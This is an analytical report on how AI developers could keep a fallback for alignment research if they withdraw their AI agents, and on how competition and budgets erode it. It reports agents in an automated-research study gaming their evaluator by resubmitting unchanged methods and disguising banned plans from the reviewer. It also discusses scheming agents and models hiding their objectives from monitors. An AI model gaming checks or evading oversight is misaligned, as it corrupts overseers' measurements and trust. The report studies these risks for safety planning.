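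Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, such as checking the claims in a string theory textbook, from process-focused evaluation, such as looking into the authors' reputation and the peer review. People usually rely on both. For example, a manager who believes an employee is honest can review her code for ordinary mistakes without searching for sabotage.

A withdrawal destroys the process-focused part of that trust. The developer can then use only the results it can verify without relying on the agent's good faith, which is easier for some kinds of research than others. Carlsmith thinks people are good at judging whether a number has improved and fairly good at judging ordinary experimental science. He thinks they have a much weaker record with what he calls conceptual research, such as working out which threats matter or whether a safety argument holds together, because they can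 judge it only by thinking and arguing about it.

He is still hopeful. He thinks developers could automate the experimental work first and use a great deal of it to improve how they evaluate the rest. He also finds it plausible that early AI systems able to match the best human alignment researchers would not scheme. But he points out that such systems might still need human supervision to be safe. Matching the best researchers would therefore not by itself make the people in a fallback redundant.

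*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) proposes a lower bar: a developer should defer to its AI if the AI reaches better conclusions than people otherwise would. The developer would first have to check this, for instance by withholding training data from after 2020 and testing whether the agents make superhuman forecasts. A developer using this standard can still keep a fallback, because it should stop deferring if it no longer believes that its AI meets the standard. The proposed check is also incomplete, because forecasts about past events have known answers, whereas a developer has to judge a safety argument before it knows whether the model is safe.

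### How agents compare with human researchers

Agents are already strong at the measurable part of alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

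For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and send it to a separate evaluator. The method's score was the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The evaluator took a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. It also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

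For all ten failures, the top-scoring method improved on the untrained model in a further benchmark that the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop and write up each idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored. The agents found a method that beat the best human idea on all seven, in 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

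Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human recruits submitted one version of each idea and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure, and picking the highest of 150 noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. The recruits may also have been weaker or less motivated than researchers at leading AI companies. The study therefore cannot show whether agents have better ideas than people, but it does show that agents can search through many ideas cheaply. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost roughly $130 at about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips used for training, while one human idea could cost $1,200 at $150 an hour.

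A second experiment is more relevant to fallbacks. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on that data, the early version scored 65% on a test of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is some evidence that a weaker model could do useful alignment work on a stronger one.

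Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the agents that cheated resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by luck, and a few tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and a misaligned agent might.

### Measurable and unmeasurable problems

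Where good benchmarks exist, a large human team looks like a poor fallback. An older model with reserved compute could probably sustain much of the work, while a small group of people guarded the benchmarks. Anthropic already keeps Opus 4.8, which did the research in the main experiment, in service alongside newer models. After a withdrawal, someone would need to check the benchmarks, because the suspect agents might have helped write them.

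The study offers no such reassurance about problems that researchers cannot yet measure, because agents need a score to work toward. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They seem to have become more careful about this since August 2026, when Anthropic's blog published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

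On unmeasurable problems, people are therefore more useful to a fallback, though perhaps less than a developer would hope, given Carlsmith's doubts about human judgment there. A team of 150 should spend its practice time finding new kinds of failure, designing tests for them and working out how much different results depend on one another. It would gain little from competing with agents to raise scores on an existing benchmark.

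### Are people too slow to matter?

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that AI systems as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. At that speed, a person would need two and a half years to do what an agent does in a month. If a rival's agents were improving its models at the same pace, human alignment researchers might not finish their first useful experiment until the results no longer mattered.

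This is a serious objection to relying on people indefinitely, but it is weaker today. METR's review of Anthropic implied that people without AI could sustain about 60% of the company's current pace, though that may be too optimistic if AI were actually withdrawn. A fallback team also only has to find the fault, decide which results to keep and test a replacement, rather than match everything the agents did.

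The developer can reduce the work further by withdrawing the same agents from research that makes its models more capable, since its safety researchers would then have less to keep up with. Redwood Research considers extra time for safety work far preferable to rushing into full deference. It also describes partial deference, in which AI systems take over some tasks while people keep others. A human fallback fits that stage best. The fallback's value of q will probably fall as agents get faster, so a developer should reestimate it every year.

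### Would the money do more good in checking the main system?

A developer could instead spend the $225 million on finding flaws in its agents' work. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of research papers and another team tries to catch them. They also propose testing agents on finished research projects whose results the agents have not seen.

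The objection is right when detection is poor. In the earlier example, the developer caught one flaw in five. Doubling that rate would double the number of withdrawals it could make in time, and therefore the value of any fallback. Better checks also help a developer with no fallback, because it can delay a release or retrain the agents.

But checking and a fallback each make the other more valuable. A developer that catches every flaw but has nobody to take over the work still suffers the full loss from withdrawing its AI researchers. The two can also share staff, so they compete mainly for the other $150 million, which pays for reserved compute and the parallel AI system. Because so few people now read flagged transcripts, the first extra dollars should probably go to checking, and the reserve should be funded soon after.

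### Could a fallback encourage riskier deference?

Insured people sometimes take more risks, and a developer with a fallback might likewise give its agents more important decisions because it believes it can recover. Carlsmith mentions a similar worry about automation in general, that people who expect to leave alignment to AI systems will become complacent about how much work they still have to do.

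The fallback in the main example leaves 70% of the loss in place. If riskier use of the agents raised the chance of a withdrawal by about 43%, the extra losses would cancel the fallback's benefit (1.43 × 0.7 ≈ 1), even before counting its standing cost. That is not a large increase, since a 1% chance would only have to rise to 1.43%.

A developer with a fallback should withdraw authority from its agents on weaker evidence, so a higher rate of withdrawal is not always a bad sign. The harm comes from giving agents more authority than the developer could take back. The developer could guard against this by deferring to agents only on work that its fallback has proved able to sustain in practice. A fallback that exists mainly on paper is the most dangerous kind, because it gives false comfort and prevents almost none of the loss.

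### Would a parallel AI system have the same flaw?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are substantially more correlated when the models share a developer or base architecture, and when they are each more accurate. An older model from the same company is therefore probably one of the least independent replacements.

Using another company's model may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. If two forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation r, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by (1 + r)/2. A second AI model would cut the variance by about 12%, while a second person with a correlation of 0.2 would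 cut it by 40%.

Research review gives a somewhat better result. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. That mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a more independent one. The experiment was also small, with a single author, and it tested ordinary mistakes in documents, which are very different from a shared tendency to deceive.

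Redwood Research expects less capable systems to be less likely to scheme and easier for people to oversee, which is another advantage of a weaker stand-in. An older model is therefore worth keeping ready at $50 million a year, provided people test it for the flaw that prompted the withdrawal.

Training a separate model every year is much harder to justify. At a 1% chance of withdrawal, even a fallback that prevented the developer's entire $20 billion loss would be worth only $200 million a year to the company, far less than the $1.5 billion the model would cost. For society, the extra spending would pay for itself if the separate model raised q from 0.3 to about 0.45. To find out whether it could, a developer would have to plant a flaw in its main research agents and see how often the separate model shared or missed it.

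## Why would competition and budgets erode it?

A developer can think its fallback is worth keeping and still give it up, because the same chips and researchers could help it beat a rival. Even without a rival, managers who need capacity for other projects can use up the reserve gradually, without anyone deciding to close it.

### A contest between two developers

Suppose two equally strong developers are competing for $100 billion, perhaps the profits from being first to fully automate AI research. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of their combined research effort. A developer puts in 1 unit of effort without a fallback and 0.98 units with a fallback, which takes up 2% of its research capacity.

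The race lasts a year, during which the fallback is worth $0.3 billion to the developer that keeps it. This value comes from the earlier insurance calculation, assuming a 5% annual chance of a withdrawal (0.05 × 0.3 × $20 billion). The table shows one developer's expected gain in billions of dollars.

| | Rival keeps its fallback | Rival cuts its fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps its fallback | 50.3 | 49.8 |
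| Developer cuts its fallback | 50.5 | 50.0 |

If both developers keep their fallbacks, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one cuts its fallback, its chance rises to 1/1.98, or 50.5%. The extra half a percentage point is worth about $0.5 billion, which is more than the $0.3 billion it gives up by cutting. Cutting also pays if the rival has already cut, because it raises the developer's chance from 49.5% back to 50%.

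Both therefore cut their fallbacks. Their chances return to 50%, so neither has an advantage, and each has lost a fallback worth $0.3 billion. The public loses much more. If a withdrawal without a fallback would cost society $1 trillion, as in the earlier example, each fallback would have been worth $15 billion to the public that year.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the same structure to describe the case for a national race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people in every cognitive field. The paper goes on to reject that case.

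A smaller fallback can survive the contest. If it takes only 0.5% of research effort, a developer that cuts it alone raises its chance of winning to 1/1.995, or about 50.13%. That gains about $0.13 billion and costs $0.3 billion, so both developers keep their fallbacks. The break-even size is roughly

s = 4B/V

where s is the fallback's share of research effort, B is its private value and V is the prize. With B at $0.3 billion and V at $100 billion, s is 1.2%.

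The fallback in the worked case cost 1.5% of a $15 billion research budget, which is slightly too much for it to be kept here. It would cost 0.9% of the more recent $26 billion budget and would be kept, provided it was still worth $0.3 billion when it covered a smaller share of the research. The comparison is rough because a percentage of the budget is not the same as a percentage of useful effort.

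Competition may shrink a fallback instead of eliminating it. A smaller fallback helps only if it still works, and a smaller reserve of chips is more likely to work than a smaller team of researchers.

### Close races and comfortable leads

In the contest, each developer either keeps the whole fallback or drops it. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an early mathematical model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, lets developers choose any level of safety.

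Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's AI works safely, the winner gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success. If the AI causes a disaster, everyone gets 0.

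Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team, the follower, by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − d. Overtaking would give the follower an expected payoff of just under s − d, while letting the leader win would give it s(1 − e). The follower holds back if s is at most d/e, so the leader chooses d/e, capped at 1.

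With a lead of 0.1 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader's AI has a 10% chance of being safe. If enmity falls to 0.2, the chance rises to 50%. If the lead falls to zero, the leader drops all precautions.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill in deciding who wins. They were surprised to find that the danger also grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. This counts against having AI developers publish their progress, because a developer that learns its rival is close behind has a stronger reason to cut its precautions.

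The model is very simplified. In it, safety subtracts directly from speed, only the winner can cause a disaster, and each team chooses once. A real developer could restore its fallback the next year, or find that safer agents make its research faster.

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, by quevivasbien, summarises a model that Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager use to study the costs of the tax. In the model, developers divide their spending between safety and performance. Safety determines the probability of a disaster, and performance determines how well a developer competes. Safety may become more expensive as performance rises, since a more advanced system may be harder to make safe.

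Among identical developers, cheaper compute raises safety only if an equal increase in spending on safety and on performance would raise safety faster than performance. Otherwise it lowers safety. Fallback capacity is probably one of the expensive kinds of safety, because its cost rises as agents improve. If so, falling chip prices would not prevent cuts to it.

Safety is also higher in their model when one developer dominates, because a dominant leader faces less pressure and can spend more on safety. It is lower when developers are evenly matched, and can be lowest when one has only a small lead, since those behind may trade safety for performance to catch up. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, by contrast, the leader is most reckless in an exact tie, and any lead makes it somewhat safer. In both models, a large lead is much safer than a small one.

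Leads at the top of the AI industry look small and brief. In thezvi's view, Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, then clearly had the best model again with Opus 5.5, at least until OpenAI's next release. A developer in that position has little room to spend on a fallback its rivals may lack.

Both models show which conditions would make cutting the fallback rational. Neither is based on data about how AI companies set their safety budgets, and neither estimates how strong the temptation to cut is.

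### Why the last human steps cost the most

Developers racing each other also have a growing reason to remove people from research. Pistillo and colleagues argue this from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that when one part of a process speeds up, the remaining parts limit how much faster the whole can go. Once agents do most of the work, the steps that people still do determine the pace.

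Suppose a research project has ten steps, each of which takes a person ten days or an agent one day. If people do every step, the project takes 100 days, and the team finishes between three and four projects a year. Automating the first step saves nine days and adds about 0.4 projects a year. Once agents do nine of the steps, the project takes 19 days. Automating the last step also saves nine days, but it raises the team's output from 19 projects a year to about 36, because each project now takes only ten days.

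| Steps automated | Days per project | Projects per year | Gain from automating one more step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 55 | 6.6 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 28 | 13.0 | 6.2 |
| 9 | 19 | 19.2 | 17.3 |

The person doing the last step is no slower than before. She costs the company more because everything else has become so fast.

Competition gives companies more reason to avoid the delay. Pistillo and colleagues report that companies expect an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself" once models help build their successors. They add that slow reviews may push companies to let agents resolve safety alerts without waiting for a person. Monitors that block suspicious actions more aggressively would probably slow the agents too.

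Amdahl's law affects some parts of a fallback more than others. Reserved chips, an older model, and a separate team that repeats finished experiments by hand all take resources from the main research without delaying it. But if a developer keeps its people in practice by having them do live steps of the main research, those steps slow it down, and they take up a larger share of the total time as the developer automates other steps.

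This could push developers towards a fallback team that is separate from the main research. Such a team would be cheaper to keep, but it might know less about the codebase it would have to take over. The main research would also stop producing people with the right skills, so developers would have to train every replacement specifically for the role.

Despite the law, companies may still keep the last person, because keeping her is faster overall if her review prevents mistakes that would take more than nine days to fix. The argument for removing a person is strongest when her checks rarely find anything, and in most years a fallback looks like that kind of check.

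### How budgets cut a reserve without a rival

A developer with no competitor would still review its budget every year, and a reserve is hard to defend in those reviews.

In the worked case, the fallback breaks even if the chance of withdrawal is 3.75% a year. At that rate, the developer has an 83% chance of going five years without a withdrawal, by which time it would have spent $1.1 billion on the fallback. The manager responsible could then show the finance team exactly what the fallback had cost, but not any loss it had prevented.

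Five years without a withdrawal are weak evidence that the fallback is unnecessary. If the manager initially thinks the annual chance of a withdrawal is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, she should still give the higher figure a 45% probability after those five years. There might also have been no withdrawal because the developer failed to notice a flaw in its agents.

Budgeting can also make loans of reserved chips permanent, because a team's allocation next year usually starts from what it used this year. If borrowers permanently keep a tenth of the remaining reserve each year, a reserve of 100 million chip-hours falls to 59 million after five years. Meanwhile the accounts improve, because borrowers do more valuable work with chips they expect to keep.

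Staff losses are even easier to miss. If 20 of the 150 fallback researchers leave each year and the company replaces ten, the team shrinks to 120 after three years and 100 after five. This can happen without any dismissals if, when researchers resign, managers decide that another team needs the position more. The first to leave may also be the researchers with the most experience of working without AI, who are the hardest to replace.

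*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes a broader version of this process. AI produces plausible work, managers conclude that it has replaced the skill behind the work, and the company hires fewer people. The problems emerge later, as experienced staff spend more time checking output and fewer juniors learn the job. Rohde argues that labour is one of the most visible costs on a company's books, and that markets reward near-term savings more reliably than apprenticeship or spare capacity.

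His paper is a synthesis with no new data, and some of its evidence is old for this field. He cites a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is a poor guide to the present, though the trial is still a good example of people misjudging AI's effect on their work. Anthropic's rapid hiring also hardly looks like restraint. The narrower risk for a fallback is that a company can hire thousands of people and still have few who practise research without agents.

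Good and bad years threaten different parts of the reserve. In a boom, customers want more compute than the developer has, so the reserve's chips are most at risk. In a slump, salaries are easier to cut, because many chips have no better use and long contracts prevent the developer from saving much by giving them up. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that slower growth could strain its liquidity, because its revenue depends on usage while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. A company in that position could end up with many idle chips but no researchers to run experiments on them.

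### Rasmussen's drift towards the boundary

Jens Rasmussen, a safety researcher, offered a general explanation for this kind of erosion in his 1997 paper *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*. He pictured an organisation working inside three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, gives its staff more work than they can accept if it crosses the second, and has an accident if it crosses the third.

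Managers look for savings to avoid bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs to avoid overload. Both pressures move the organisation closer to the point where accidents happen, because people constantly try small variations in how they work and keep the ones that save money or effort.

The financial and workload limits are easy to notice, because managers see the accounts every month and staff know when they are exhausted. The accident boundary is much harder to locate, and an organisation may discover it only by crossing it.

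Rasmussen thought layered protection makes this worse. When a system has several defences, a person can neglect one without consequence because the others still hold. Each person's shortcut is safe only while nobody else takes one. At an AI developer, a manager might cancel a recall drill because the monitors are working well, while the monitoring team accepts a higher rate of missed alerts because the company has a fallback. Neither would see any harm until an agent got past the monitors.

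His account also explains why safety campaigns tend to fade. A campaign pushes people back from the boundary for a while, but the pressures to cut cost and effort never stop. Rasmussen preferred making the boundary visible and letting people practise coping near it. For a fallback, that would mean running regular drills and publishing the results, such as how many chips borrowers returned on the first day and how much research the team finished without the main agents.

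The model is weak as evidence because Rasmussen drew it largely from accidents, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, where investigators could trace the drift backwards. There are fewer studies of organisations that stayed safe under the same pressure. His account shows how a reserve could erode through ordinary, sensible decisions, but it doesn't estimate how quickly or how often this happens.

### What happens when only some work is measured

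Pay and promotion can speed up the drift. In a 1991 paper, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered an employee who divides her attention between several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. A bonus for the measured tasks makes her work harder on them but draws her attention away from the others.

Suppose a company judges a manager of 40 researchers on benchmark scores and on whether models ship on time. It also asks her to have four of them practise working without AI, but it has no good way to measure how ready they are. She might earn a bonus if her researchers spend an extra week on the next model, but not if they spend it practising. She may keep some practice going because she thinks it matters, but the larger the bonus, the more money she gives up by doing so.

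Holmström and Milgrom showed that when a job has several tasks, an employer may do best to pay a flat salary even if it can measure one of them perfectly, provided employees will do a reasonable amount of each task without a bonus. A company could therefore damage its fallback by measuring and rewarding other work better, without cutting anything from the fallback itself.

They also recommended giving easily measured work and hard-to-measure work to different people. An AI developer could give the fallback its own manager, with no bonus tied to releases. That would remove her temptation to neglect it, but she would still have to compete for chips and staff with colleagues who can prove what they achieved. If much of her pay came in shares, she would also still gain from a successful release.

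A good direct measure of the fallback would help. Counting its researchers or reserved chips would be easy, but a company could meet both targets with researchers who never practise and chips that nobody can reclaim. A surprise drill is harder to fake but costs more.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic gave an unusually direct account of these pressures in a draft of its IPO prospectus, which Wang and Soni (2026) reviewed in September for *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. The company called its safety work "resource-intensive", described the returns as unclear, and told investors that it must divide limited funds among computing power, expensive AI talent and safety.

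The draft did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research, but the company had said separately that safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute in a sample week in July. If the same percentage applied to the $15 billion research budget, safety work would receive $900 million, and a $225 million fallback would take a quarter of that. A developer that charged the fallback to its safety teams would force them to choose between present research and insurance against a future withdrawal.

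The public version followed in October. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that Anthropic's models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. The company added that it may become less able to measure how aligned its models are, because they have become better at hiding their objectives. It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident. A developer that cannot buy enough insurance has more reason to keep its own reserve.

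The filing also describes competitive pressure. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic said a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. According to thezvi, the company told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, and that it would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic also warned that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures.

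Anthropic also warned that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. If one developer's fallback helps prevent such an incident, its rivals benefit without paying for it. Both developers therefore lose more if they both cut their fallbacks, but neither has any more reason to keep its own, because the extra benefit goes to its rival.

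Companies write risk factors like these partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed investors, so they list almost anything that could go wrong. Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, says companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic sees safety as competing for limited resources, but not evidence that the company has underfunded safety as a result.

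Shareholders may also have less power to demand cuts than they would at other companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance investors' financial interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A board that wanted a fallback could probably keep one over investors' objections. The founders' control would do less to prevent the slow losses that come from decisions too small to reach the board.

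### When the reserve could survive

The contest gives the whole $100 billion to one winner, which is a strong assumption. AI companies sell to different customers, and a company that finishes second can still earn a great deal. If at least $41 billion of the prize were split equally between the two developers regardless of who won, a developer that cut a 2% fallback while the other kept it would gain less than $0.3 billion, and both would keep their fallbacks.

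Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that even the winner of a race to AGI could completely dominate the losers. They write mainly about countries, but a company that can catch up after losing has less reason to cut its fallback to win. However, if managers expect whichever company automates its research first to gain a permanent lead, they will act as if the winner takes everything, even if they are wrong.

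A larger prize shrinks the fallback that can survive competition. CBS News reports that investors were expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion. If developers were competing for that much, the largest fallback that could survive would take 0.12% of research effort. On a $15 billion budget, that is about $18 million, too little to pay for the $50 million parallel AI system in the worked case.

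Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's other main objection is that people who favour racing underestimate its dangers. In the contest, a developer that expected a withdrawal to cost $34 billion instead of $20 billion would value the fallback at slightly more than $0.5 billion and keep it. Developers may therefore cut too much because they underestimate their own risk. If so, better information about that risk would help even without an agreement between them.

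The pressure to cut the fallback also depends on how long the race lasts. If the same race lasted two years, the fallback would be worth $0.6 billion over that time, while cutting it alone would still gain about $0.5 billion. The pressure is greatest when developers think the finish is close. Pistillo and colleagues report that leading AI companies expect to finish handing off their research between 2027 and 2028.

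A developer that is far ahead may keep its fallback. If its research effort is nine times its rival's, spending 2% of that effort on a fallback lowers its chance of winning from 90% to about 89.8%. That is an expected loss of $0.18 billion, and the developer keeps the fallback. If its effort is only three times its rival's, the expected loss is $0.38 billion, and it cuts the fallback. The lead needed to protect the fallback in this example is very large, and no such lead is visible among the top developers now.

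Spare cash is another kind of slack, and Anthropic has plenty. In the contest, a developer that gives up 1% of its effort, or $150 million of a $15 billion budget, is assumed to lose $250 million in expected winnings. A company with that much cash would normally keep buying research until an extra dollar brought in only about a dollar. At that point, the fallback in the worked case would cost it about $225 million, less than the roughly $300 million the fallback was worth.

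That escape works only if the company can buy more chips and hire more researchers, and the researchers are harder to find.

Safety might also attract enough customers to cover its cost. Anthropic told investors that "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI, in the draft that Wang and Soni reviewed. In the contest, about $0.2 billion of extra profit would be enough for both developers to keep their fallbacks. Earning that profit would take almost $1.9 billion in extra sales at the 11% adjusted operating margin that thezvi gives for Anthropic's third quarter, or somewhat less if new sales have a higher margin than average.

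However, customers can reward only what they can see. A business can notice when a model it bought leaks data or deletes files, but it cannot tell whether the developer could continue alignment research without AI agents. To be rewarded for keeping a fallback, a developer would have to show buyers the results of its drills, and buyers would have to care. Banks, hospitals and governments might care, because they would suffer if a supplier had to withdraw a model and could not repair it.

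A fallback is most likely to survive these pressures if it is cheap. Competition and budget reviews give managers little reason to delete stored models or cut the researchers who check the agents' work. The large reserve of chips and the months of practice without AI are much more vulnerable to cuts, because they cost the most in ordinary years and contribute the least to the next release.

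## Have AI developers kept the resources they set aside for safety?

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a developer was cutting its fallback or had ever kept one. Pistillo and colleagues note that AI companies disclose information about handoff voluntarily and sporadically, and each uses its own measures. It is unclear whether any leading developer holds a reserve like the one in the worked case.

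The closest evidence is what has happened to the resources that developers promised or gave to safety work in general. The comparison is imperfect, because a safety team uses its compute every week and complains when it runs short, whereas a fallback's chips might sit unused for years with no one asking for them. But a company that fails to protect its safety team's compute will probably find it even harder to protect a fallback's chips.

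### What OpenAI promised in 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The New Yorker later estimated that this could be worth more than $1 billion, in a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Spread evenly over four years, that is at least $250 million a year, compared with $225 million for the fallback in the worked case.

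OpenAI did not explain how it would count the 20%. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year. The word "secured" was also vague, since it could include chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

The words "to date" mattered even more, because they tied the promise to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. Any chips it bought later would add to its total compute but not to the amount it had promised. OpenAI's spending on compute has since grown about threefold a year, according to You's analysis for Epoch AI. The table assumes that its capacity grew at the same rate, starting from 100 units in the first year.

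| Year of the pledge | OpenAI's capacity | Share if it gives 20 units a year | Share if it gives 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Even on the generous reading, OpenAI's promise would amount to less than 1% of the company's compute by the final year, though the promise sounded like 20%.

### What the team received

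Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn, on condition of anonymity, that OpenAI never gave the team the promised compute. The team received a far smaller amount through the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter.

A four-year promise reviewed every quarter would face 16 reviews. If each review has a 95% chance of leaving the allocation intact, the chance that it remains intact after all 16 is 44%. With annual reviews, the chance would be 81%.

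Between reviews, OpenAI's researchers could ask for extra compute, known as "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said that senior managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. The sources said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

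If Kahn's sources are right, the team asked for more compute and was refused while it was still far below 20%. This counts against the innocent explanation that a team of about 25 people could not have used a fifth of a large company's compute.

OpenAI's leaders may also have thought that other work would do more for safety. After Leike resigned, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, described an approach based on rigorous testing of each new model. Kahn reads this as a shift away from theoretical work on controlling much more powerful systems. That judgment may have been reasonable, but the company had promised compute for four years and was now making the judgment every quarter.

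Five sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then reinstated him. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, and these sources said his absence left the team with nobody influential enough to win arguments over compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. The first account would mean that the team's compute depended on one executive's standing in the company, while the second would mean that even a co-founder could not secure enough.

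The team did produce some research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Anthropic later gave its agents the same kind of problem. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute had held back more ambitious projects.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after it was formed, moving its remaining members to other work. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

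### How strong is the evidence?

A New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in April 2026, reported the size of the shortfall. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) covered it at the time. In the passage that thezvi quotes, four people who worked on the team or closely with it said it had received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, which had the company's worst chips.

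Farrow and Marantz also report that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the reporters that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 | OpenAI's announcement |
| The team was sometimes short of compute | Leike's public posts |
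| Managers routinely refused its requests for more | Unnamed sources, in Kahn |
| It received 1–2% of the company's compute | Four unnamed people, in Farrow and Marantz |
| Most of that was on the oldest chips | One unnamed researcher, in Farrow and Marantz |
| OpenAI has continued to honour the promise | OpenAI's 2024 letter to US senators |

The evidence that the team had too little compute is strong, because one of its leaders said so publicly, on the record, and people inside the company gave two sets of reporters similar accounts. The exact percentage is less certain. Kahn's six sources and the New Yorker's four may include some of the same people, so they can't be counted as ten independent witnesses. OpenAI also disputes the team's belief that it kept its better chips for work that made money.

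Kahn's sources took a risk by talking to him, even if some had grievances, and they wanted anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let the company take back vested shares from former employees who criticised it, though Altman said it had never done so and that he was changing the terms.

### OpenAI's own account

In 2024, OpenAI replied to a group of US senators who had asked whether it would honour the pledge. It wrote that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had then secured to AI safety over several years. It said the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that it was continuing to uphold it.

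The original announcement partly supports this. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but also said that it expected many teams to contribute. Other teams may therefore have used compute that counted towards the promise, so the 1–2% figure alone doesn't prove that OpenAI broke it.

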